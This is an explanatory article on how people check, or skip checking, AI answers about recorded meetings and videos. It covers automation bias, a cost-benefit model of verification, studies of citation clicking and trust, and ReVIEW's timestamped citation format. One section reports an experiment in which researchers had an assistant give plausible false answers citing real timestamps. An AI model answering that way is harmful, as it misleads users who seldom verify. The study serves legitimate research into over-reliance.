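# Designing Interfaces for Checking AI Answers Against Source Video and Audio

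## What checking an answer against a recording involves, and why people skip it

AI systems now answer questions about recorded meetings, lectures, interviews and medical consultations, and they draft summaries and official documents from the same recordings. Many of them attach a timestamped citation to each statement, which links to the moment in the recording that should support it. AI systems sometimes hallucinate, which means they produce statements that their source does not support. Designers add the links so that people can catch these errors by checking the recording, but this works only if people open the links.

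People accepted automated answers without checking them long before AI could summarize a meeting. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, measured this habit in simulated cockpits in the 1990s, and later experiments tested whether people do the same with AI advice.

### Recording, transcript, answer, citation

Suppose a residents' association records a 40-minute committee meeting. A member who missed it asks an AI assistant what the committee decided about the roof. The assistant answers that the committee approved a quote of $15,000 and links to 23:10 in the recording.

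This exchange has four layers: the recording at the bottom, then the transcript, the answer and the citation. Only the recording, the original audio or video, counts as evidence, and even it can miss things, such as a voice too far from the microphone or a figure that someone wrote on a whiteboard off camera. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript, and may write "fifteen thousand" where the treasurer said "fifty thousand". The assistant composes the answer, often from the transcript, and can go wrong even when every transcribed word is right. It may rely on the committee's warm response to the quote at 23:10 and miss that, at 36:40, the committee put off the decision until a second roofer had visited. The citation can be wrong even when the answer is correct, for example if it links to 12:10, where somebody reads out last year's price.

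The mistakes a check can catch depend on which layer the member goes back to. Reading the transcript to the end would reveal the postponement but not the misheard figure, because the answer and the transcript share that mistake and only the audio can settle it. Playing ten seconds at 23:10 would let the member hear the true figure, but not what was said at 36:40. The supporting interval, the stretch of recording that contains the evidence for a statement, can be longer than the linked clip or split between two places. Omissions are even harder to catch, because if the answer leaves out a condition that the committee attached to its approval, the reader has no statement to doubt and no link to open.

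To check an answer, the member has to suspect it may be wrong, find the passage, play it, follow it in context and compare it with the answer's wording. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people handle false AI output and separates three parts of this process. Skepticism is recognizing that a response may need checking, verification is checking it against another source, and reliance is letting it affect a decision. A person can be skeptical and never check, or can check and miss the error. Nearly all the experiments in the review measured reliance, and few measured skepticism or verification.

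Finding and playing the relevant part of a recording is slow. A reader can skim several pages of written minutes in a moment, but listening to this meeting takes 40 minutes, or 20 at double speed. Searching the transcript for "roof" helps if the committee used that word and the software transcribed it correctly. This time and effort is the verification cost, and much of what follows depends on it.

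### Accepting and rejecting

The member can accept the answer or reject it, and the answer can be right or wrong, which gives four outcomes.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts it** | Correct acceptance | Over-reliance |
| **The person rejects it** | Under-reliance | Correct rejection |

A designer has to track both how often people accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones. Say that 5 of an assistant's 100 answers are wrong. Someone who accepts all 100 gets 95 right answers but has an error detection rate (the share of wrong answers that people reject or correct) of zero. Someone who rejects all 100 catches every error, but has a false rejection rate (the share of right answers that people reject) of 100% and gets no benefit from the assistant. In experiments with AI advice, over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) is the more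 common failure, according to Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, call these failures "misuse," which is inappropriate reliance on automation, and "disuse," which is the rejection of what automation can do. They add that reliance is often a matter of degree. The member, for example, might well believe that the committee approved something and still doubt the figure.

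Rejecting a wrong answer also leaves the person without a right one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates this with two imaginary people, Avery and Blake, who use an AI that is right 10% of the time. Both can always tell when it is wrong. Working alone, Avery gets 80% of the problems right and Blake 50%. With the AI, Avery gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% right and Blake 55%, so their results remain far apart even though they detect errors equally well. Similarly, someone who hears at 23:10 that the committee was still arguing has yet to find the actual decision, which is somewhere else in the recording.

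### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by doing what the aid recommends without verifying it, or despite contradictory information. A person makes an error of omission by missing a problem because the aid did not report it. In the meeting example, the member makes an error of commission by telling the neighbors that the roof is settled, and an error of omission by never hearing of a basement leak that the AI's summary left out.

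Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both in a simulated flight task, which Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail. Eighty students each completed eight trials of a little over eight minutes at a computer. In one quarter of the screen, they used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which demanded the most constant attention. Two other quarters showed a map and a set of gauges, and students had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. For half the students, an automated aid in the remaining quarter announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

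The trials contained 100 events. The aid gave no prompt for six of them and a wrong prompt for another six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events without prompts (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts (65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although instruments on the same screen contradicted each prompt.

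Aided students still did better overall, handling 88.67 of the 100 events correctly against 83.68 for unaided students. They did worse on the 12 events that the aid did not announce properly, but their lead on the other 88 (83.03 against 71.85) more than made up for it.

The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. It was about 94% reliable, both in announcing events and in recommending the right response, while their average estimates were close to 81% and 82%. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions.

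Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 more students, who worked alone or in pairs. In training, some learned that they could verify the aid's prompts, some learned that they must, and others learned about automation bias. Half saw the word "Verify" beside every prompt. Neither working in pairs nor seeing the word "Verify" made a detectable difference to either kind of error. Training changed the number of wrong prompts that people followed, but not the number of errors of omission. Blanchard and colleagues similarly conclude that, for present-day AI, general warnings that a system can make mistakes are among the easiest measures to deploy but have the weakest and most mixed effects. A small-print warning under each answer about the roof is unlikely to get many people to check the recording.

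Professionals have made the same kind of error as students in a laboratory, who have little to lose. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which the cockpit's alert system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Skitka gave the magazine several reasons for such behavior, including that people like mental shortcuts, put in less effort when they share a task (even with a computer), and readily treat the computer as an authority.

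Complacency is a closely related problem, in which a person monitors an automated system too little and so misses its failures. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), and argued that attention is central to each. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. On this account, a person can look straight at a reading that contradicts the aid and fail to take it in. Similarly, a member checking a recording might open the link, let the clip play while answering email, and come away satisfied.

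Few people can fully understand a complicated automated system. Lee and See argue that when people can't, trust guides how much they rely on it. Design should therefore aim for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse. Trust in an assistant that answers questions about recordings is hard to calibrate because the assistant's reliability varies with the question. It may be reliable about who chaired the meeting but poor on figures spoken over traffic noise. A person who never opens a citation also gets no evidence of how reliable the assistant is, unless an error comes to light some other way.

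### Gathering the evidence or giving the verdict

The harm an unchecked error does depends partly on which part of the work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate any of the four to any degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

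For the roof question, a tool that transcribes the meeting and lists every passage about the roof automates acquiring the information. If it also sorts the passages and notes that the committee's position changed between 23:10 and 36:40, it has done some of the analysis. A bare reply of "approved, $15,000" is harder to classify because it has the form of analysis, but a member who acts on it without looking further has in effect let the assistant decide. An assistant that then emails the roofer has automated the action as well.

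In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey examined what happens as automation extends further along this sequence and does more at each point. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, people who had more of it coped worse and understood the situation less well. The harm seemed most likely to appear once automation went from analyzing information to selecting the action. Skitka and colleagues found the same tradeoff with a single aid, and the meta-analysis found it across a range of designs.

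None of those experiments concerned questions about recordings, so applying their results to a meeting assistant is an inference, though a reasonable one. It favors interfaces that show the relevant passages alongside the verdict or before it. However, a member who has to read three passages and draw a conclusion loses some of the time the assistant was meant to save. A timestamped citation is a compromise. The assistant gives its verdict immediately, and the person can open the evidence with one click, but has less reason to do so after seeing the verdict.

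### When a check is worth its cost

Attention and trust help explain how people come to skip a check, but not whether skipping it is a mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat over-reliance as the result of a choice, though not always a conscious one. A person can do the task alone, verify the AI's suggestion or simply accept it, and weighs the effort of each option against its likely benefit. On this view, an explanation from the AI reduces over-reliance only if it makes verifying take much less effort. Many earlier experiments had found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance, and the researchers suggest this was because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

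Researchers tested the idea on 731 online workers, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. The highlighting made no detectable difference to over-reliance on small and medium mazes (10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares), but reduced it on large ones (50 by 50), which were hard to solve unaided. When the researchers gave the path as written directions instead, people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation.

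In one further experiment, over-reliance fell when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. In another, participants could give up part of a 100-credit reward for an explanation, and they gave up about 19 credits more for highlighting than for written directions.

A plain-text citation such as "23:10", which leaves the member to open the file and drag a slider, is much like the written directions. A link that opens the player at that moment is much like the highlighted path. But this comparison makes the link look more useful than it is. Whenever the simulated AI was wrong, the researchers drew its path through a wall of the maze, so anyone who followed the path carefully would find the error. In the version that made the error most obvious, the path turned blue after it crossed the wall, and over-reliance fell to zero among the 15 people who saw it. A citation can't expose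 an error that way unless the system has already detected it. The maze task was also low-stakes and had one right answer, and some participants found it fun.

Fok and Weld claim more generally that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's recommendation. They tabulate 29 combinations of task and explanation from published experiments and look for cases in which the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in all five combinations where the explanation enabled verification. It also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three, showing the AI's recommendation and confidence score without the explanation had the same effect. The pattern is striking, but the test is less independent than it looks because Fok and Weld sorted the explanations into the two groups themselves, already knowing the experiments' results.

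Fok and Weld's examples help in judging which questions a citation can settle. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source can settle where Albert Einstein was born, but highlighted phrases from a film review cannot settle whether the review is favorable, because the rest of the review may outweigh them. Similarly, one clip from a meeting can confirm what figure the treasurer gave, but it may not confirm whether the committee was in favor. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits and ask which is nearest. Showing the path to one exit barely helps, because the reader needs to see the shortest path to each of the three. Checking what the committee finally decided is difficult for the same reason, since a clip of an approval cannot rule out a later reversal. If a clip fails to support an answer, the citation is bad, but the answer may still be true.

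A line of arithmetic makes the trade-off explicit. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong answer and *C* the verification cost, with loss and cost both in minutes. A check changes the outcome only if the answer is wrong and the check exposes it, which happens with probability *p* × *q*, and it then saves *L*. So a check pays when

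*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

Suppose that 5% of the assistant's answers are wrong, that a check would reveal four errors in five, and that a member who acted on a false report about the roof would spend an hour on corrections and apologies. A check then saves an expected 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes. If finding the passage takes 4 minutes, the member loses 1.6 minutes on average by checking, so it is reasonable to skip it. If a link cuts the job to 15 seconds, checking saves the member a little over 2 minutes on average, even though the assistant's accuracy and the stakes haven't changed.

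If a check takes 4 minutes and the other figures are unchanged, checking is worthwhile only when the assistant is wrong more than 8.3% of the time. For a 15-second check, the threshold is about 0.5%. If the error rate is held fixed instead, a 4-minute check is worthwhile only when a mistake would waste more than 100 minutes, and a 15-second check when it would waste more than about 6 minutes.

By this reasoning, a person can over-rely on an AI without being foolish. Under the usual standard, which Fok and Weld call outcome-graded reliance, accepting an answer is appropriate if it turns out to be right. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which accepting an answer is appropriate if the AI can be expected to do better than the person. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999%, deferring to the AI is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. The member who skips a 4-minute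 check and repeats a false figure has over-relied by the outcome-graded standard but chosen well by the strategy-graded one. A designer who wants fewer such cases will gain more by lowering *C* than by blaming the member.

An interface affects how many errors a check catches as well as how long it takes. If the member never rejects a right answer, an answer that passes the check is still wrong with probability *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*), or about 1% when *q* is 0.8. Suppose instead that the link plays only a few seconds, which is too little context to expose most errors, and *q* drops to 0.2. The check is still worth its 15 seconds, since the expected benefit is 36 seconds. But an answer that passes has a 4% chance of being wrong, barely below the 5% before the check, and the member may now feel sure of it.

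A check can also lead the member to reject a right answer, for example because the audio is muffled. If this happened in one in twenty checks of right answers, and each needless rejection wasted 10 minutes, the 2.4-minute benefit would shrink by about half a minute. A 15-second check would still be worthwhile, but a check that was barely worthwhile before might no longer be.

### Where the calculation fails

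The flight simulation is the hardest case for the cost-benefit account. Students could check a prompt by glancing at another part of the same screen, yet they followed two wrong prompts in three. Plausibly, mistakes mattered little to them because they were working for course credit, and the joystick task made even a glance difficult. But if *L* or *C* can be adjusted afterwards to fit any result, the result barely tests the account. The pilots are also difficult to explain this way, because they knew that one alert was not enough and had other indicators to consult. Attention explains their behavior better. The bonus experiment is stronger evidence that calculation plays some part, because the researchers set the stakes in advance and behavior changed as predicted.

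People may also have the wrong value for *p*. They may overestimate the AI, but they can also underestimate it, as the students in Skitka's study did. The students put the aid's failure rate at nearly one in five when it was about one in seventeen, and their lower opinion of it did not protect them from its errors. Even with the correct average, the member would still need to know whether this answer is the doubtful one, and true and false answers can be equally fluent and confident. Blanchard and colleagues found more promise in telling people where a system tends to fail than in telling them that it can fail, though the evidence is still thin. For recordings, that would mean placing warnings where figures, names or overlapping speech occur.

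People can get into the habit of skipping checks even when checking is worth the effort on average. With the figures above, one check in 25 finds an error on average, so a member who carefully checks 20 answers has a 44% chance of finding no errors and could easily conclude that checking is a waste of time. One way to try to interrupt this habit is cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think or commit to a view before they can accept an answer.

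The formula also assumes that the person who spends time checking is the one who suffers the loss if an error is missed, as the member does in the example. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted consultation note without checking it saves time, but the patient bears most of the harm if the note has the wrong dose. Skipping the check can therefore be worthwhile for the doctor even when it isn't for the doctor and patient combined. A faster link to the recording reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it.

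## How often people check sources, and how unopened citations affect trust

The cost-benefit account predicts that people will often skip a check if it means searching through a recording. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, measured how often people skip it and how many wrong answers follow. Their 917 participants answered 8,253 questions about YouTube videos, some with an AI assistant and some without. Of the studies discussed here, this one is closest to someone asking about a recorded meeting. Studies of text chatbots and web searches show how often people open written sources, and two experiments tested whether citations raise trust even when people don't open them.

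### Answering questions about videos

Each participant completed three rounds, each with three questions and three videos on one topic: the 2025 Louvre robbery, the history of the Olympic Games, or the 2023 loss of the Titan submersible. Only one of the three videos contained the answer to a given question, such as what percentage of the Louvre's rooms have security cameras. Some participants got videos of about a minute or less, and others got videos of roughly one to five minutes.

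The researchers also randomly assigned people to one of three conditions. One group had only the videos. Another also had a helpful chat assistant running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a model that can process video. The last group had the same assistant for two rounds, but in the third round it gave plausible false answers without warning. Participants with the assistant could watch the videos, ask the assistant, or do both. All participants rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a segment as watched if the person had played more than half of the stretch that contained the answer.

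The helpful assistant nearly made up for not watching the relevant segment. On long videos, people without an assistant got 86.2% of answers right when they had watched the segment and about 50% when they had not. With the helpful assistant, the figures were 93.3% and 85%. On short videos, accuracy was lower among people who had skipped the segment, by 29.7 percentage points without an assistant and 5.3 points with the helpful one.

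When the assistant gave deceptive answers, accuracy among people who had not watched the segment dropped to about 20%, little better than the assistant's own 8% to 10% in that round. People who had watched the segment did far better, though they still scored 9.4 points below the no-assistant group on short videos and 5.1 points below it on long ones.

People's confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 whether they had no assistant, a helpful one or a deceiving one, and was only slightly lower among those who had not watched. People who got four in five answers wrong were almost as confident as people who got most of them right.

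The helpful assistant saved people about 10% of their time on short videos and 25% on long ones. The saving grew with practice, rising on long videos from 16.5% in the first round to 37.1% in the third. With the deceiving assistant, people still saved 24.1% on long videos in the third round, but on short videos they took 1.5% longer than people with no assistant. The researchers suggest that some participants became suspicious and spent the time checking its answers.

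The logs give some support to that explanation. The table shows what people did before each answer in the third round.

| Before answering, the person… | Short videos, helpful | Short videos, deceiving | Long videos, helpful | Long videos, deceiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| asked the assistant and opened no video | 42.3% | 39.7% | 58.8% | 51.3% |
| asked, then watched the relevant segment | 7.9% | 15.7% | 9.9% | 13.8% |
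| asked, then opened the video but missed the segment | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| opened the video first, then asked | 9.8% | 10.6% | 8.8% | 8.2% |
| never asked the assistant | 38.7% | 31.8% | 20.9% | 21.8% |

These percentages include answers from people who never used the assistant. When people asked the deceptive assistant first, they then watched the relevant segment for 27% of answers on short videos and 20% on long ones. With the helpful assistant, they did so for 15% and 14%.

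The evidence that deception prompted more checking is good for short videos and weak for long ones. In the deceived group, the share who asked and then watched a short video rose from 8.8% in the second round to 15.7% in the third. For long videos, the share rose from 10.7% to 13.8%, but it had already been 13.3% in the first round, when the assistant was still honest.

### How far the video results reach

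Participants chose whether to watch, so watching does not explain the whole gap between watchers and non-watchers. Careful people may watch more and also answer more accurately for other reasons. In the no-assistant group, 17% of answers came from people who had opened nothing, which suggests that some were not trying hard.

Comparing whole groups avoids this problem because the researchers assigned people to them at random. On long videos, combining watchers and non-watchers in proportion to their numbers gives an overall accuracy in the low 40s with the deceiving assistant, compared with about 76% with no assistant. The false answers therefore reduced accuracy, though the benefit of watching is uncertain.

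The deception also came after two rounds in which the same assistant was right 90% to 97% of the time. Møller and colleagues stress that their results reflect trust built up in those rounds, rather than a general response to a deceptive assistant. By the reasoning of the previous section, someone who has just had six questions answered well can reasonably skip the next check. Ordinary assistants seldom switch suddenly from mostly right to mostly wrong. They make scattered errors, as the helpful assistant in this experiment did in 3% to 16% of its replies, depending on the round and the length of the videos. The experiment shows how badly people can do when a reliable assistant fails without warning, but it doesn't measure how often they miss occasional mistakes.

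The participants were also online workers with little at stake, so they may have checked less than someone who had to act on the answer. But they may have checked more because their videos lasted five minutes at most, so checking took far less time than it would for a member with a 40-minute meeting recording.

### Whether the assistant cited timestamps

The experiment's relevance to timestamped citations depends on what the assistant showed people. In instructions published in an appendix, the researchers told both versions of the assistant that they should be able to answer questions about specific moments and timestamps. They required the helpful version to refer to videos by title, but did not ask it to attach a time to each statement. They told the deceiving version to refer to real timestamps, images and people while getting the facts wrong, and gave it an example answer in which a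 crowd appears "at 1:32" with a false number of protesters.

Some of the false answers therefore probably included a time that existed in the video, but the researchers do not report how often either version gave a time. The interface they describe is an ordinary chat window with no links from the answers to the player, so a participant who wanted to check an answer had to pick the right video and find the place by hand.

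The experiment is therefore a baseline for checking without linked evidence, and it does not prove that people ignore timestamped links. It also cannot show whether real timestamps made the false answers more convincing, because no group received false answers without them.

In the logs, after asking the deceiving assistant about a long video, people went on to open a video for 84 answers, and for 22 of those they missed the relevant segment. A link to the right moment could have helped them, because they had already decided to look. It would have helped less with the 231 answers where the person asked the assistant and opened no video, unless the easier check had persuaded some of those people to look.

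### Text chatbots and search summaries

People seldom open written sources, even though these are usually quicker to check than video. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates use nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, and recorded how often they hovered over or clicked on a reference. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Participants' satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, and stayed high even for systems whose references the researchers had rated as less accurate.

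The students were asked to judge whether each answer was accurate, but nobody mentioned the references. People without that task might check even less. But some questions, such as why leaves change color in the fall, were familiar enough that a student might judge the answer without a source, and a student can read a visible source name without touching the mouse. Twelve people are also too few to rank nine systems. The systems date from July 2025 and differed in the number, quality and layout of their references, so ChatGPT's lead does not show which design works best.

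Rates outside the laboratory can be much lower. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, examined a month of web browsing by 900 US adults. When a results page included an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google places above many results, people clicked one of its cited sources on about 1% of visits. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted only the first three links and collected the summaries the following month, when some may have changed. People also clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of these visits, and some of those clicks may have been to check the summary. Many searches also concern things that nobody would bother to verify.

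How often people open sources also depends on how an interface displays them. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), an experiment in which people wrote essays with help from an AI system, each person saw about 26 citations. In the layout where they had to click a badge to reveal a source, they clicked about four times on average.

People can also question an answer within the chat. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, drawn from two large collections of real conversations. A language model classified the messages. About three-quarters of the pairs had a checkable answer and a reply that engaged with it, and in 28.7% of those, the user disputed the answer or asked for support, such as a source.

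That percentage is not comparable with the click rates, because it measures how often people voice doubts and cannot show how often they check sources. It leaves out everyone who read an answer and never replied. It includes people who disputed an answer from their own knowledge, and messages such as "Are you sure?", which return the question to the system that may have made the mistake. The records also contain no clicks, so a user who opened a source, found that it supported the answer and moved on is counted as having accepted the answer without scrutiny.

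Those doubts are spread unevenly. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, the most skeptical tenth had a request for support or a challenge in more than 70% of those exchanges. These highly skeptical conversations were more common when people sought technical help (14.0%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%). An average checking rate for a meeting assistant could likewise hide a few conversations with many checks and many with none.

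Biswas and Lin also found that answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the relevant pairs, but contained a web address in only 1.33%. The true gap is probably smaller. In a small audit, the software that detected such appeals was right about two-thirds of the time, which would bring the 31.9% down to about 21%. The saved conversations had also lost some links that users may have seen. In the Perplexity records, about 40% of the answers with citation-like wording had no surviving source.

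Low checking rates limit how many errors citations can help people catch. If a person checks one answer in ten at random, and checking a wrong answer exposes the error 80% of the time, they will catch 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of the errors. People do better if they can tell which answers look doubtful. But even if they checked 27% of the wrong answers, the rate found among people who first asked the deceiving assistant about a short video, they would catch only about 22% of the errors.

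### What an unopened citation does to trust

An unopened citation can make an answer more believable without helping anyone catch its errors. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this in an experiment with 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024. Participants read answers that Google's AI had given to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and climate change. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable references, and 814 saw the same text without them. The remaining participants saw other variations. Everyone rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

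References raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.121 points. Both effects are small, and the evidence for them was weaker in a second test that reshuffled people between the groups. The probability of such differences arising by chance was below 0.1% in the main analysis, but about 3% for trust and 4% for sharing in the second test.

For seven of the questions, Li and Aral also made versions in which they replaced one reference with a broken link or an irrelevant page. Trust in these versions was 0.021 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that references raise trust even when invalid or hallucinated. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that one bad link among the references does little to reduce trust, because they did not test answers in which every link was bad.

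People spent about six seconds longer on each question when it had references, and most of this difference came from the first few questions. But the researchers found no sign that people noticed the bad links, even when one appeared in the first answer. It is unclear how many people opened a reference, because the recorded clicks could have been anywhere on the page.

One of Google's AI answers, about government policy to fight inflation, happened to include measures for fighting *deflation*, such as higher public spending and lower taxes, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation." The title alone could have alerted a reader to the mistake, but this was one of the three questions on which references significantly raised trust.

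Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, recorded whether people checked citations and how much they trusted the answers. Each of the 303 participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT and had no citations, one citation or five. Each citation was a number in brackets that showed a web address when the participant moved the mouse over it. Some participants saw addresses relevant to the answer, while others saw addresses that the researchers took at random from earlier people's questions.

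Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, though the difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that citations raised trust by 0.394 points and that making them random lowered it by 0.268. Random citations would therefore raise trust by about 0.13 points compared with none, which is too little to distinguish from zero in an experiment of this size. This makes the evidence weak for the paper's claim that trust rises even with random citations.

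But the estimated penalty for random citations is doubtful too. Participants hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%), and without hovering they could not tell a relevant address from a random one. Answers with random citations that people had checked averaged 7.55, roughly half a point below the usual rating for cited answers. To explain the whole penalty, checking would have had to lower trust in those answers by well over two points. People who had found a random citation also did not trust the following answers less. Chance differences between the participants in the two groups are a more likely explanation, especially since the analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people. For most answers, people saw only a number in brackets, which seems to have raised their trust regardless of the source it cited.

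People checked citations more often when an answer had five than when it had one. In the five-citation group, 59 of 101 people hovered over a citation at least once, compared with 24 of 96 in the one-citation group. Some of the difference could be accidental, since a mouse is more likely to cross one of five citation numbers than a single one. Hovering showed only an address, so even these participants had not read the source. People also gave lower trust ratings to answers they checked, but the data cannot show whether they checked because they already doubted the answer or whether checking lowered their trust.

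Citations raised trust by about 1.5% of the full rating scale in Li and Aral's experiment and 4% in Ding and colleagues'. Neither increase reflected better answers. Li and Aral used the same text with and without references. Ding and colleagues had ChatGPT write the answer first and then searched the web for pages to cite, so the sources didn't affect the answer. Trust rose without any change in what the system could do, so it became less well calibrated in Lee and See's terms.

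Neither experiment measured whether people then act on more wrong answers, and trust can change without a change in reliance. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that breaks an AI's answer about research papers into separate claims and links each one to evidence. People who used it trusted the AI less than they did with ordinary citations, but they relied on it just as much. Citations might similarly raise trust without changing what people do. Visible sources may still affect opinions. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), people who saw citations in a sidebar came to agree more with claims about the topic, although the way sources were shown made little difference to how people behaved.

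None of these trust experiments used recordings, so applying their results to timestamps is an inference. If it holds, a member who sees "23:10" beside the $15,000 quote will believe the quote slightly more without playing the clip, even if the link leads to the discussion of last year's price.

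## Linking each statement to a moment in the recording

Speech recognition records when each stretch of speech begins. A timestamped citation works only if every later step keeps that time, through to the button that the reader presses. ReVIEW, an application from Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), lets people ask questions about recordings they have uploaded. It is a useful example because its code is public. AWS's *Accelerate video Q&A workflows using Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases, Amazon Transcribe* (2025) explains how it builds the links.

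### From upload to button

When a user uploads an audio or video file, ReVIEW sends it to Amazon Transcribe, a speech recognition service, and rewrites the result as lines of text that each begin with a time. A mistake in these times affects every link that follows. OpenAI's transcription service, for example, accepts files of up to 25 MB, so developers have to compress or split larger recordings. OpenAI's *Build a Speaker-Aware Meeting Intelligence Pipeline with Audio Diarization* (2026), a guide for developers, tells them to correct the times when they rejoin the parts. If the first part of the roof meeting lasts 20 minutes and nobody corrects the times, the discussion at 23:10 is labeled 3:10, and its link opens at the wrong moment.

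ReVIEW then splits the transcript into passages and stores an embedding of each one (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) in a searchable index. Shorter passages locate a statement more precisely but keep less of its context. AWS's *Create a knowledge base for multimodal content* describes this trade-off for systems that index audio and video directly, where developers can set the passage length from 1 to 30 seconds, with a default of 5. A treasurer can state a figure in five seconds but often needs longer to explain what it covers.

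If the user asks about several files, ReVIEW converts the question into an embedding too, finds the passages closest to it in meaning and gives them to a language model. If the user selects a single file, ReVIEW skips the search and gives the model the whole transcript. The whole transcript is safer for the roof question because it includes the postponement at 36:40. A search might return only the passage at 23:10, which is just as much about the roof.

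Searching by meaning also ignores the order of events. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (Kumar, 2026) describes a system that searches captions of video frames. Kumar found that a question about the beginning of a film could return a frame from anywhere in it. Similarly, a question about what the committee *finally* decided could return a moment from anywhere in the recording.

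ReVIEW's prompt includes a note that the text comes from automatic transcripts and an instruction to answer in JSON, a text format that programs can easily read. The answer must be a list of partial answers, each citing a file name and a time. ReVIEW parses the reply, joins the partial answers and shows a button for each citation. Clicking the button starts the recording at the cited time. In the current version, hovering over a citation also starts playback, according to AWS's *Recorded Voice Insight Extraction Webapp (ReVIEW)*, the page that accompanies the code.

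### The answer as data

Suppose the residents' association uploads recordings of its May and June meetings, and the member asks what is happening with the roof. In ReVIEW's format, a reply with two partial answers and three citations could look like this:

```json
{
  "answer": [
    {
      "partial_answer": "The committee has a quote of $15,000 for the roof.",
      "citations": [
        {"media_name": "may-meeting.mp4", "timestamp": 1390}
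      ]
    },
    {
      "partial_answer": "In May it put off its decision until a second roofer had visited, and that visit took place in June.",
      "citations": [
        {"media_name": "may-meeting.mp4", "timestamp": 2200},
        {"media_name": "june-meeting.mp4", "timestamp": 245}
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The times are in seconds, so 1390 is 23:10 in the May recording, 2200 is 36:40, and 245 is 4:05 in the June recording. The member sees two sentences and three buttons. Because each citation is a separate item, a program can check it and turn it into a link without searching the text for phrases like "about 23 minutes in."

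The format has a start time but no end time, so the reader can't tell where the supporting passage ends. It also identifies a recording by its file name, which is ambiguous if two files are named "meeting.mp4". AWS's *AudioSourceDetails* describes another Amazon product's citation format, which has fields for an end time and a unique media ID. Another field shows whether the cited text comes from a transcript or a summary, which is one step further from the recording.

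Developers may not need the language model to write times. According to AWS's *Testing and querying multimodal knowledge bases*, the company's search service now returns a start and end time with each passage of audio or video. The application can use these times to play the right part of the file.

Even a precise time becomes wrong if someone edits the recording. If the secretary trims two minutes of small talk from the start of the May meeting, every link to it will open two minutes too late. The system has to transcribe the new version or shift the stored times.

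### Checks before a link appears

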